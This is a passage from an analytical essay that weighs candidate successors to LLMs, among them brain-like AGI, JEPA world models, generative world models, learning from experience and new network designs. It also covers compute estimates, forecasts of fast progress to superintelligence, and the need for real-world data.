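One critic thought we might not recognise the answer if we already had it, and quoted Millidge's statement that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Millidge's figures partly support this. He estimates that the two main language areas, which take up about 6% of the cortex, are equivalent to between 400 and 700 billion weights. Google's PaLM, a leading LLM in 2022, had 540 billion weights and was already better than people at some language tasks and worse at others. So the cortex did not seem to use its connections much more efficiently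 than an LLM used its weights. More recently, Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* summarised research that found strong correlations between signals inside language models and activity in the human language network.

However, two systems may represent language in similar ways just because they have both learned the same language, even if they learned it quite differently. Millidge calculates that somebody who read nonstop for 80 years would take in only about 10 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what an LLM trains on. He therefore suspects that the brain learns more from each example.

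Millidge also writes that nobody has much idea how the brain does credit assignment, which means working out which connections to change after a mistake. LLMs do this by gradient descent, using an error signal that travels backwards through the whole network. Neurons send signals in one direction, so the brain can't use quite the same method. Antikythera's *Ourselves* reports that researchers have devised more biologically plausible versions, and that there is some evidence of such learning rules in the brain. So Millidge thinks machine learning has captured a good deal of what the cortex does, but he leaves open how the cortex learns to do it. Byrnes's case depends mainly on that learning.

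The same critic pointed out that several newer network designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer without substantially beating it. The critic took this as a sign that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. But these designs change the network and keep the rest of the LLM recipe, including gradient descent and human text. As another commenter noted, the bottleneck may be in the overall approach. The comparison is good evidence that a cleverer network won't change much by itself, but it provides very little evidence about what a different way of learning would do.

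### Wouldn't someone have found it already?

The reward for finding a much better recipe would be enormous, and thousands of capable people are looking for one. Byrnes concedes that big, profitable breakthroughs seldom arrive many years later than they could have. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These are weak examples because nobody was spending billions of dollars to improve suitcases or bats. A better example is causal inference, which confused statisticians for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

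He drew a comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. On whether it would have been solved if companies had spent billions on it, he wrote, "I dunno! Maybe!" He also didn't think that a hard problem must have a complicated solution, since many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them.

In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved it. The basic point of the analogy still holds, since we now know that a proof existed and that able people with strong incentives to find it missed it for 167 years. A learning algorithm could have escaped notice in the same way.

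But the analogy no longer suggests that such a problem will stay unsolved for long. The analogy also counts against Byrnes's expectation that LLMs would help find the new paradigm only in the way Google and programming tools do. Claude's part in the proof went well beyond that, and an LLM might do something similar for learning algorithms. Finding those algorithms would be harder in one respect, because nobody has stated precisely what the cortex computes.

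Nobody has yet written a short version of Alpöge's proof, so the question of elegance is still open. Williams mentions a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and that mathematicians are still checking. If it holds up, Byrnes could fairly say that what was missing was an idea and that billions of dollars were not essential.

The episode should also make everyone less confident in predicted dates. According to Williams, even Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

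### How much computing it would take

Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could go from random weights to adult human level on about one gaming graphics card. He puts the total at a thousandth of the computing that developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, so his figure comes to about $2\times10^{22}$.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes was 75% confident that a single RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He based this on an estimate of how much computation the brain does. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, and on average a signal crosses each one between once a second and once every ten seconds. If each crossing is worth one arithmetic operation, the brain performs at most $10^{14}$ operations per second. The RTX 4090 can perform $8.3\times10^{13}$.

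Byrnes considers this estimate generous to the brain, because simulating a machine's parts takes far more computation than doing the machine's job. A Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz, but a programmer trying to emulate one perfectly struggled to do so on a PC a thousand times faster. Good-enough emulators had run on PCs in the 1990s. By analogy, Byrnes would lower the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, though he says he has no justification for that number.

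Brains and LLMs differ surprisingly in how much computation training takes relative to use. Growing from a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. The corresponding ratio for LLMs is several hundred million, by one estimate that Byrnes cites. He has no good explanation for the difference.

Byrnes's figures are consistent only if the card works very efficiently. At $8.3\times10^{13}$ operations per second, $2\times10^{22}$ operations would take 7.6 years, but he says many months. The card could finish in under eight months if it ran at $10^{15}$ operations per second. In a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a critic concedes that the card can reach that speed, but only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers. Activity in the brain is sparse, with most connections silent at any moment,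 and graphics cards handle sparse work badly.

Memory could be a problem too. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which is more than the card's 24. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brains and computing, thinks training would need about a thousand cards, mainly because of memory. Byrnes kept his estimate, and expects researchers would in practice use about ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks. Even Cannell's thousand cards would be a small cluster by the standards of an AI company.

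A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* approached the question through the price of a human lifetime. Suppose the brain performs $3\times10^{14}$ operations per second, three times Byrnes's upper limit, and learns for $10^9$ seconds, or about 32 years:

$$3\times10^{14}\ \text{per second}\times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds}=3\times10^{23}\ \text{operations}$$

The commenter put the price of that much computing at about $200,000 in 2025 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 within five years. A chip that does $10^{15}$ useful operations per second would need about 83,000 hours to do the computation, so the 2025 price works out to about $2.40 per chip-hour.

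The estimated cost of a lifetime of learning depends heavily on how many operations the brain performs per second. Joe Carlsmith's report, introduced in Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes*, estimates between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ signals across synapses per second, with 1 to 100 operations for each. At the same price per operation, a lifetime of learning would then cost between about $7,000 and $67 million. Millidge's estimate is much higher, at $100 million to $1 billion, because he counted the brain's connections and assumed that each would cost as much to train as a weight in GPT-3. Neither estimate can settle whether a better way of learning is available, because the lifetime method assumes the brain's way of learning and Millidge's assumes an LLM's.

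A large AI company could afford any of these sums, so computing power probably isn't what holds brain-like AGI back. But each sum is the cost of one successful run by people who already know the algorithm. Another commenter asked why anyone should count one lifetime and leave out the vast trial and error by which evolution produced the brain. The estimate's author would give both figures some weight, but less to evolution, which seems extremely inefficient.

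### From first results to superintelligence

Byrnes expects that once the new paradigm does anything that looks impressive, it will need only another 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as a system that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects this last stage to take two years or less. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on LLMs, has millions of person-years of research between similar points.

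His main analogy is AlphaZero. It took a lot of work to get a program to learn Go from scratch and reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond. An LLM starts with human knowledge and may get stuck near human level, whereas there is no particular reason to expect a system that reached human understanding on its own to stop there.

Greenblatt draws nearly the opposite lesson from Go. He estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more computing, and earlier Go and chess programs spent many years in the human range. He expects the first brain-like systems to be inefficient too, so somebody would automate large parts of AI research on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine an early version with an LLM, which would make the transition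 even more gradual. Byrnes doubts that adding imitation would help, just as a module that made a student repeat whatever she heard would probably interfere with her understanding it.

Greenblatt gives a 3% chance to an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years of research seems the least secure of his numbers. His computing figures rest on counts of synapses and signals, but the research estimate depends on the brain's algorithm being close to all-or-nothing, which the genome argument doesn't show.

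Byrnes said in June 2025 that AGI would "probably" take 5 to 25 years, arriving between 2030 and 2050. He thinks five years can be long enough because LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Judging by the state of the research, he doubted that AGI would arrive in less than five years. One reader saw no reason to expect a better paradigm within ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. A commenter gave about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if progress on LLMs fizzled out.

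### Brain-inspired research in 2025 and 2026

Theories of the cortex have been moving closer to machine learning. In 2025 the University of Oxford announced a model by Kevin Nejad, Rui Ponte Costa and colleagues in which different layers of the cortex have different jobs. The upper layers combine recent input with context to predict the next sensory input, and a deeper layer receives the actual input. The model learns from the difference between the two, much as an LLM learns by predicting the next token. It also reproduced some responses seen in mice. A good theory of this kind would weaken Byrnes's claim that the brain does something quite different from an LLM, but so far the model has handled only small laboratory tasks.

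Maps of the brain have improved faster than theories of how it works. In April 2025 a large American project, MICrONS, published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses, along with recordings of activity in tens of thousands of its neurons. A similar map of a piece of human cortex, with 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, takes up 1.4 petabytes. Researchers finished mapping the whole brain of an adult fruit fly in 2024, and a simulation based on the map correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and help start feeding.

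That simulation used fixed connections, so it could not learn anything. A wiring map shows a brain after it has learned, much as a file of weights shows an LLM after training. It would be hard to work out gradient descent from that file. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but they still can't simulate everything the worm does. Byrnes thinks that once somebody understands the outline of the algorithm, researchers will quickly fill in the details from 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

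Some brain-inspired learning systems have produced measured results. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the company Sapient Intelligence, links a slow module to a fast one, imitating the different speeds at which brain regions work. With only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples, it scored 40% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, ahead of some much larger LLMs of the time. When ARC Prize, which runs the test, replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score hardly changed. Most of the benefit came from letting the model refine its answer repeatedly.

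AXIOM, a 2025 program from the company Verses, is closer to what Byrnes has in mind. It draws on a theory of the brain called active inference, builds a model of the objects on the screen and learns without gradient descent. It mastered several simple arcade-style games within 10,000 steps of play. But its designers built in the assumption that the world consists of separate objects that move and collide, which suits arcade games but would help little with tasks such as handling a bakery's invoices.

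Most AI developers aren't looking to the brain at all. An essay in the *Machine learning* section of The Transmitter argues that AI's recent successes have come from moving away from neuroscience, and that this trend will probably continue.

None of this is strong evidence for or against Byrnes's view. He predicted that the new paradigm would look like a minor academic speciality until shortly before it succeeded, but most minor academic specialities stay minor. Better evidence would be a program that started from random weights, with no human text to copy, and learned several unrelated skills about as quickly as a mouse does.

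## Other candidate paradigms and what each would change

Brain-like AGI would change what an AI learns from, how it learns and when, but nobody has built it. Several other proposals would change less but have produced more results so far. An LLM resembles a consultant because it has learned mostly from descriptions of work, improves only a little at one task by practising another, and retains almost nothing it learns on the job. A new kind of AI that removed any of these weaknesses would undermine forecasts based on LLMs.

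### Predicting an encoding of what comes next

The best-known alternative comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. LeCun spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, then left and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In July 2026 he told a conference in Paris that LLMs are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

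This argument is stronger as a claim about the kind of data than about the amount, since the child has watched cups fall and the LLM has mostly read about it. The amounts are similar. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes per second, that comes to about 115 terabytes. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens of four bytes each has read about 120 terabytes.

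LeCun's design is called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Suppose a camera watches a robot push a tray of rolls along the bakery counter. Nobody can predict where every crumb will land. The company's launch statement, AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), gives this sort of unpredictability as the reason why generative systems do badly with data from cameras and other sensors. A JEPA therefore doesn't try to predict the picture. An encoder $E$ turns each picture $o_t$ into a list of numbers, $z_t = E(o_t)$. A predictor $F$ takes that encoding and the robot's action $a_t$, and predicts the encoding of the next picture. Training makes the error small:

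$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \|F(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\|^2$$

Suppose the encoding is a single number, the tray's distance from the oven. The tray is at 20, the robot pushes it, and the predictor outputs 28. The encoding of the next picture is 30, so the loss (the squared error) is 4, and gradient descent adjusts the networks to reduce it.

Unfortunately, there is an easier way to reduce it. If the encoder outputs zero for every picture, the predictor can output zero too, and the loss is zero although the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One group of remedies makes the encoder and predictor hard to adjust together, for example by comparing the prediction with the output of a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder. Randall Balestriero of Brown University and LeCun consider such devices ad hoc, and proposed a cleaner one in *LeJEPA* (2025). They add a penalty to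 the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here $Z$ is the set of encodings of many pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. SIGReg is small when the encodings form a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. A collapsed encoder maps every picture to the same point, so its penalty is large.

The remedy works well enough that *LeWorldModel* (2026) used it to train a JEPA from raw pixels with only 15 million weights. But Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that the encodings don't form a round cloud. They argue that the prediction term conflicts with the penalty because it ties an encoding's length to its direction, whereas in a round cloud the two are independent. Their version constrains lengths and directions separately, and it reached the same accuracy on a standard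 image test in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

A JEPA can also learn the wrong things without collapsing completely. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained one on videos of robot arms in many different rooms. The encoder kept information about the room and discarded information about the arm, because a room is very easy to predict. Plans based on these encodings were no better than leaving the arm still. The researchers solved this by adding a requirement that the action taken between two successive pictures be predictable from the pictures' encodings.

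### Planning with a JEPA

Once a JEPA can predict the effects of actions, it can plan without further training. A person supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into $g$. The planner then searches for the actions whose predicted result $\hat z_H$, after $H$ steps, is closest to it:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\ \|\hat z_H - g\|$$

If the goal is a tray position of 50, and three candidate pushes are predicted to leave the tray at 28, 44 and 70, the planner chooses the second. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from LeCun's group at Meta, describes a planner that samples 800 candidates, keeps the best, samples another 800 near those, and does this ten times. The robot carries out the first action, takes another picture and plans again.

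The system first learned from a large collection of ordinary video. It then learned the effects of actions from under 62 hours of robot recordings, with no labels to show which attempts had succeeded. Its developers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings. The system moved a cup to the right place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. An older robot model called Octo, which copies human operators, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. But the researchers helped the new system by giving it photographs of the intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup, and by trying several camera positions before choosing one.

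The photographs were necessary because errors build up when the model predicts many steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues, who include researchers at AMI and New York University, try to solve this with a stack of JEPAs, in which each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The upper levels kept track of the robot's position but not its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead. The top level plans a rough route, and the levels below work out how to follow it. With three levels, the robot reached its goal in 73% of trials, compared with 18% for a single level, and used less computing. Adding a fourth level reduced the success rate to 63%. They haven't yet run the planner on a real robot, and have only compared its planned movements with a human expert's on real-robot recordings.

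*Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) deals with the case where the upper level sets a goal that the lower level can't reach. Through practice, the upper level learns where the lower level actually ends up. After about 10,000 practice episodes per group of tasks, the system completed 50.7% of a set of long simulated robot tasks.

JEPAs also show early signs of improving predictably with size. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fits a scaling law to models trained on many kinds of robot and finds that models that predict better also plan better. According to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026), the largest predictor has 8 billion weights, and the law is AMI's riskiest public bet because outside researchers had not replicated it by mid-October. AMI has said much less publicly about products. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports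 that one of AMI's vice-presidents said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase".

JEPAs remove one of the consultant's weaknesses for physical tasks, since they learn from recordings of things happening. They seem to transfer well between laboratories, but nobody has shown that learning to move cups helps with anything very different. Most also stop learning before they are used. A method by Ying Wang, LeCun and others is a partial exception, because it adjusts a world model while planning, for instance when an object weighs less than expected (NYU CDS, *The CDS Monthly Research Feature*, 2026).

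It is less clear what a JEPA would do for the bakery's owner. Video would show that the queue got shorter after a price rise, but not which customers had gone to the supermarket. A JEPA could learn from the shop's ledger instead, and Balestriero has already applied the idea to financial data. But an LLM could train on the ledger too. The hard part is getting the ledger, and a JEPA doesn't make that easier. Triggs (2026) makes the same general point in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?*, that a JEPA doesn't remove the need for training data.

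### World models that generate the scene

Most other developers of world models do try to predict the picture. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) gives two examples. World Labs' Marble creates three-dimensional scenes from a description. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 lets a user spend a few minutes exploring a place such as a snowy mountain at dusk, and make it rain. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a newer model, trained on text, images, video and 3D data, that can generate up to a minute of high-resolution video. The model is a transformer, and the company expects it to keep improving with more computing, so the approach has a lot in common with that of LLMs.

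Systems like these can give an agent a place to practise, but they don't choose actions. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 combines a world model with an agent. The world model learned how the video game Minecraft works from recordings of people playing. The agent then practised inside the model and became able to mine diamonds in the game itself, which takes thousands of actions in a world that is different each time. The method still depends on people having played the game first, but the agent can practise things that nobody in the recordings did.

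*V-JEPA 2* directly compares the two approaches on robot arms, testing a JEPA against Cosmos, a video-generating model that the researchers had trained further on robot recordings. Cosmos failed every time at moving a cup or a box to its goal, while the JEPA succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos needed 4 minutes to choose each action and the JEPA 16 seconds. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, describes this as a 15-fold speed advantage under comparable conditions, but the JEPA considered ten times as many candidate actions, so it was about 150 times as fast per candidate. The comparison was also unfair to Cosmos, because considering fewer candidates made it more likely to miss a good action. The researchers had also designed the JEPA, and they knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

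JEPAs' predictions are also harder to inspect, according to the survey. A person can watch a generated video and see that the model predicts the cup will float, but can't easily see that in a list of 1,000 numbers. The two approaches are more alike than LeCun suggests in his criticism. Danijar Hafner, who led Dreamer 4, points out that his system learns from pixels but also makes its predictions in an abstract space. He doubts that it is wise to compress the world as much as a JEPA does. Balestriero, on the JEPA side, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstractions are useful.

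If generated worlds became accurate enough, they would considerably weaken the consultancy comparison, because agents could practise many tasks for which nobody has built an RL environment. This is most plausible for physical work, such as shaping loaves, and least plausible for simulating a bakery's customers, since video of them gives a model little evidence about what they would do at prices they have never seen. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worries that the field will treat "world model" as the answer to every gap between present AI and AGI. She gives the example of a system's ability to recognise the limits of its own knowledge, which a better simulation of physics may not provide.

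### Learning from experience without human data

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, proposed a larger change in 2025. They argued that AI had learned most of what it could from human data and should now learn mainly from its own experience. An agent would act in one continuous stream over months or years and learn from the results of its actions instead of from human text.

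This requires a reward. AlphaZero's came from the rules of the game, which determine who has won. Silver and Sutton expect agents in the real world to use things that somebody already measures, such as profit, exam results or a patient's heart rate, with people adjusting how much each one counts. For the bakery, the owner might choose

$$r = \text{profit} - 2\times\text{wasted loaves} - 50\times\text{complaints}$$

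A week with a profit of $900, 40 wasted loaves and 3 complaints scores 670. If a price rise lifts profit to $1,000 and complaints to 8, the score falls to 520, so the agent learns to put the prices back. If the owner had forgotten to include complaints, the same two weeks would have scored 820 and 920, and the agent would have learned to raise prices further. She could correct the formula only after noticing the problem, perhaps from a shorter queue.

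An opinion piece, 钛媒体's *AI 没书可读之后，两个 AI 教父赌上了相反未来*, compares the reward to a judge. A chessboard or a compiler gives reliable feedback immediately, but feedback in business is often late and sometimes wrong, since a campaign can raise sales this month and damage the firm over a year. This is the main difficulty with the proposal, and better learning algorithms would only partly overcome it.

Outside games, the method has had its clearest successes on problems where a computer could supply the reward. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game. Without copying human solutions, it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of zeros and ones, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with 47 multiplications instead of the previous best of 49. In the same year DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory used RL to train a controller for the magnets that hold the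 hot gas in a fusion reactor. The controller practised in a simulator and then worked on the real machine. But physicists already had a good simulator of the reactor, and nobody has one that predicts which bread a neighbourhood will like. The controller also stopped learning before it was used, so it doesn't demonstrate the lifelong learning that Silver and Sutton have in mind.

Mathematics is a mixed case. DeepMind's AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof practised on millions of problems, using a proof checker to test its answers. But it began with a language model trained on human text, and people had written most of the original problems. The best results of this kind have come from combining human data with experience, as LLM developers do when they add RL to pretraining.

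If an agent could learn from experience in any job, then unlike the consultant, it would not rely on descriptions, and its knowledge would not be fixed. It would still be uncertain whether what it learned in one job would help it in another. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same algorithm, but it started from random weights each time, so what it learned about chess did not help it play Go.

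### People who have left the LLM laboratories

Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, around this idea. Other researchers who helped build LLMs have also left to look for alternatives, though they disagree about what LLMs lack.

Jerry Tworek is the most striking example, because at OpenAI he thought large-scale RL was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he expected that AGI might arrive in 2025. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) describes an interview with him and Rohan Anil, one of the leaders of pretraining for Google's Gemini. Tworek now says that RL has not brought us to AGI. He saw scores rise with every generation of models, while reliability in real work rose much less. He says this is because researchers design training tasks for the abilities they want, then test the models on similar tasks.

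Reed says much the same, but Tworek puts more of the blame on the fact that models stop learning when developers release them. He and Anil founded Core Automation to build a system that keeps learning. They think that neither of the usual substitutes is good enough: a context window is too small for years of experience, and fine-tuning needs too many examples and damages old skills. They want to build the ability to learn into the network by meta-learning, which means training a system to be good at learning. In general form, the aim is

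$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(U_\phi(\theta,e)\big)\big]$$

Here $e$ is a new experience, $U_\phi$ is a rule that changes the weights $\theta$ in response, and $\ell$ measures how badly the system does afterwards on both old and new tasks. In ordinary training, engineers choose the rule, usually gradient descent, whereas meta-learning searches for a better one.

In the earlier example of catastrophic forgetting, gradient descent corrected the rye order, $w_1+w_2$, but made the staffing figure, $w_2+w_3$, wrong because it changed $w_1$ and $w_2$ equally. A rule trained to protect old skills could have raised only $w_1$, from 5 to 9, and both answers would have been right. Such a rule is trivial to find for three weights, but it may be extremely hard to find for billions of weights that are each used in many tasks.

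Tworek also argues that learning from experience need not mean RL. A person learns to kick a football by trying repeatedly and correcting their aim, which is a lot like RL, but can learn mathematics by comparing definitions and thinking, without an obvious reward. He suspects that the brain uses several learning mechanisms. If so, it will be harder to copy than Byrnes expects, because one algorithm for the cortex would not be enough.

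In the interview, Core Automation's founders say a new system should learn from few examples, keep its old skills and run efficiently on real hardware. They don't insist on abandoning the transformer. A forecaster can't tell from these aims whether the company is close to achieving any of them. Still, it is informative that someone who pushed RL further than almost anyone came to think it wasn't enough.

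Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, has disclosed even less. His company, Safe Superintelligence, was valued at $32 billion in 2025 and had no product by July 2026. 钛媒体 reports his view that the supply of data is limited and that progress now depends on new algorithms. The article also describes the company as a bet on rewards that a computer can check, but this seems to be the writer's guess, since the company has not disclosed its methods.

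AMI has been much more open, publishing papers and code that let others check the results. Louis Castricato has also moved to "physical AI". AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that he was in his eighth year of LLM research when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end. Departures like these show that some well-informed people doubt the LLM approach. They are weaker evidence about which replacement will work, since the people leaving have chosen quite different ones.

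### New networks with the same training

Some proposals that sound radical would hardly affect the consultancy comparison. A state-space model, such as Mamba, replaces the part of a transformer that looks back over all the earlier tokens. It keeps a running summary $h$ of fixed size and updates it with each new token $x_t$:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

The output $y_t$ then helps to predict the next token. A transformer processing a 10,000-token text stores something for every token, while $h$ stays the same size however long the text is. Long texts therefore take fewer computing resources to process, but some details may not fit in the summary and be lost.

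Diffusion language models write text in a different order from ordinary LLMs. Developers hide a random share of the tokens in a text and train the network to fill them in. To write something new, the network starts with every token hidden and reveals many at each step, so it can be much faster than a model that writes one token at a time. LLaDA, an open diffusion model from 2025 with 8 billion weights, was about as capable as an ordinary LLM of the same size.

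Both kinds of model still learn from human text by assigning probabilities to missing words. For next-token prediction, it is easy to show why a different network should end up with the same faults. Suppose $p$ is the true distribution of the next word in the training text and $q$ is the model's prediction. The average loss is

$$L(q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term depends only on the text, and the second is zero when the model matches the text exactly. No property of the network appears in the formula. In the card game described earlier, Market wins more often than Gold. If 90% of guides recommend Gold, a model that matches them has a loss of 0.33. A model that gives Gold a probability of only 60% has a higher loss, 0.55, although it is closer to the truth about the game. Training would therefore push both a transformer and a state-space model towards the same bad advice,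 though the better network would reach it sooner.

This argument applies to a perfect learner with unlimited text. Real networks have to generalize to situations their training text doesn't cover, and two designs might do so differently. A better design can also make LLMs cheaper or more capable, which matters for forecasting the pace of progress. But there is no particular reason to expect it to remove a weakness that comes from the text.

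Changing what the model predicts can matter more, even when the text stays the same. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained text encoders on the captions of web images. One version, a JEPA, learned to give similar encodings to two descriptions of the same scene, and another learned to predict the next token. For a set of captioned images, they then measured how many of each caption's ten nearest neighbours were also among its image's ten nearest. The JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to match the next-token version trained on 900 million, about 42 times as many.

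With more training, the JEPA of 109 million weights beat every LLM tested, the largest of which had 72 billion. But the score only rose from 0.154 to 0.184, or from about 1.5 shared neighbours in ten to 1.8. The method also requires knowing which captions describe the same scene, and plain text doesn't contain that information. The test measures how similarly a text model and an image model organise the world, so it doesn't show that the JEPA could do any task better.

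The way a model learns from records may matter too. In a 2024 study that 蒋 describes, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave reasonable routes but did badly when a detour was necessary, apparently because it had never formed a usable map. So even a record of people doing a task may not be enough if the model learns only to continue the record.

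### Reasoning in hidden states

Anil complains that the transformer does too few steps of computation in a row. Byrnes's argument about linear algebra rests on the same limit. A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning, but Anil regards that as a patch for a design flaw.

Models that reason in hidden states feed the network's internal numbers back into it without first turning them into words. In the earlier example, that would carry 128,000 bits back to the bottom layer instead of about 17. This might help with problems that are hard to put into words. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, described in the section on brain-like AI, got much of its score on visual puzzles by repeatedly refining an internal answer.

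Longer reasoning can help a model make better use of what it knows, and perhaps of a difficult textbook in its context window. A recurrent LLM would therefore give more thoughtful advice about running a bakery, for example. But it would still have no experience of running one, because it would be trained on the same text and would lose its hidden state when the task ended, unless the system had some way to store it.

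### Adding vision and robot control

Robots that run on LLMs mostly belong to the current paradigm, though they look like a new one. Developers usually start with a network trained on text and pictures, then train it to output movements by imitating robots that people control. The network still predicts what people did, and its weights stay fixed during use.

The training data, however, now include recordings of the work itself, such as a robot folding a shirt. For physical tasks that people have demonstrated, the model no longer has to rely on descriptions, just as code in the training text removes that need for programming. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots of this kind tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in their training data. This showed that skills could transfer between homes, but not that they could transfer between jobs. The recipe claim holds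 here because the training is still LLM-style, but the profile claim fails because the resulting systems can do some physical tasks.

### The candidates compared

The table includes brain-like AGI for comparison. "Before use" means that developers normally fix the weights when they release the system.

| Candidate | What it learns from | When it learns | Weakness removed | Best result to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
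| JEPA world models | Video and recordings of robots | Mostly before use | Learning from descriptions, for physical tasks | Robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories moved a cup to its goal in 80% of trials |
| Generative world models | Video, images, 3D scenes and recorded games | Before use | Learning from descriptions, if the generated world is accurate enough for practice | An agent mined diamonds in Minecraft after practising inside its own model |
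| Learning from experience (Silver and Sutton) | Its own actions and their measured results | Throughout use in the proposal, but mostly before use so far | Learning from descriptions, and no learning in use if the proposal works | Superhuman play at board games; control of a fusion reactor's magnets after practice in a simulator |
| Core Automation | Undisclosed, though it should include experience after release | During use, as an aim | No learning in use, if it succeeds | None disclosed |
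| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown | None disclosed |
| State-space and diffusion language models | The same text as LLMs | Before use | None | Roughly level with transformers of similar size |
| Reasoning in hidden states | Usually the same data as LLMs | Before use | None, though it allows longer reasoning | 40% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 with 27 million weights |
| LLMs with vision and robot control | Text, pictures and human demonstrations | Before use | Learning from descriptions, for tasks that people have demonstrated | Robots tidied rooms in homes that were not in their training data |
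| Brain-like AGI | Its own experience, from random weights | For as long as it runs | All three, if somebody finds the algorithm | None |

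## How much real-world data a new learning algorithm would need

Whichever of these candidates works best, its developers might need real-world data both to test whether the new algorithm is any good and to teach it the job. If both take only a little data, a company could design a much better learner inside a data centre and have it running bakeries soon afterwards. Reed's consultancy comparison would then apply to LLMs but not to their replacement. If either takes a lot of data, the comparison would at first apply to the replacement too.

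Reed thinks a new learning algorithm would need a great deal of real-world data. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues the opposite in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026).

### Data that nobody has yet

Reed argues that a more data-efficient algorithm, the usual answer to a shortage of data, would not help with most tasks because the relevant data don't exist. In Reed's view, even a huge gain in efficiency achieves nothing "if the sum of relevant data is 0".

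Reed argues that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't produce the practice data for some tasks, because the data don't exist until people act. Suppose a bakery owner wants to know how many people would pay $9 for a walnut rye loaf in a neighbourhood where nobody has ever sold one. No records contain the answer, because the customers haven't yet made up their minds. Reed connects this problem to the work of two economists. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners who abolished the market for machines and materials would have no prices for them, and so couldn't tell which way of using them was cheapest. Friedrich Hayek added that the knowledge behind prices is scattered among millions of people and is revealed by what they choose to buy and sell.

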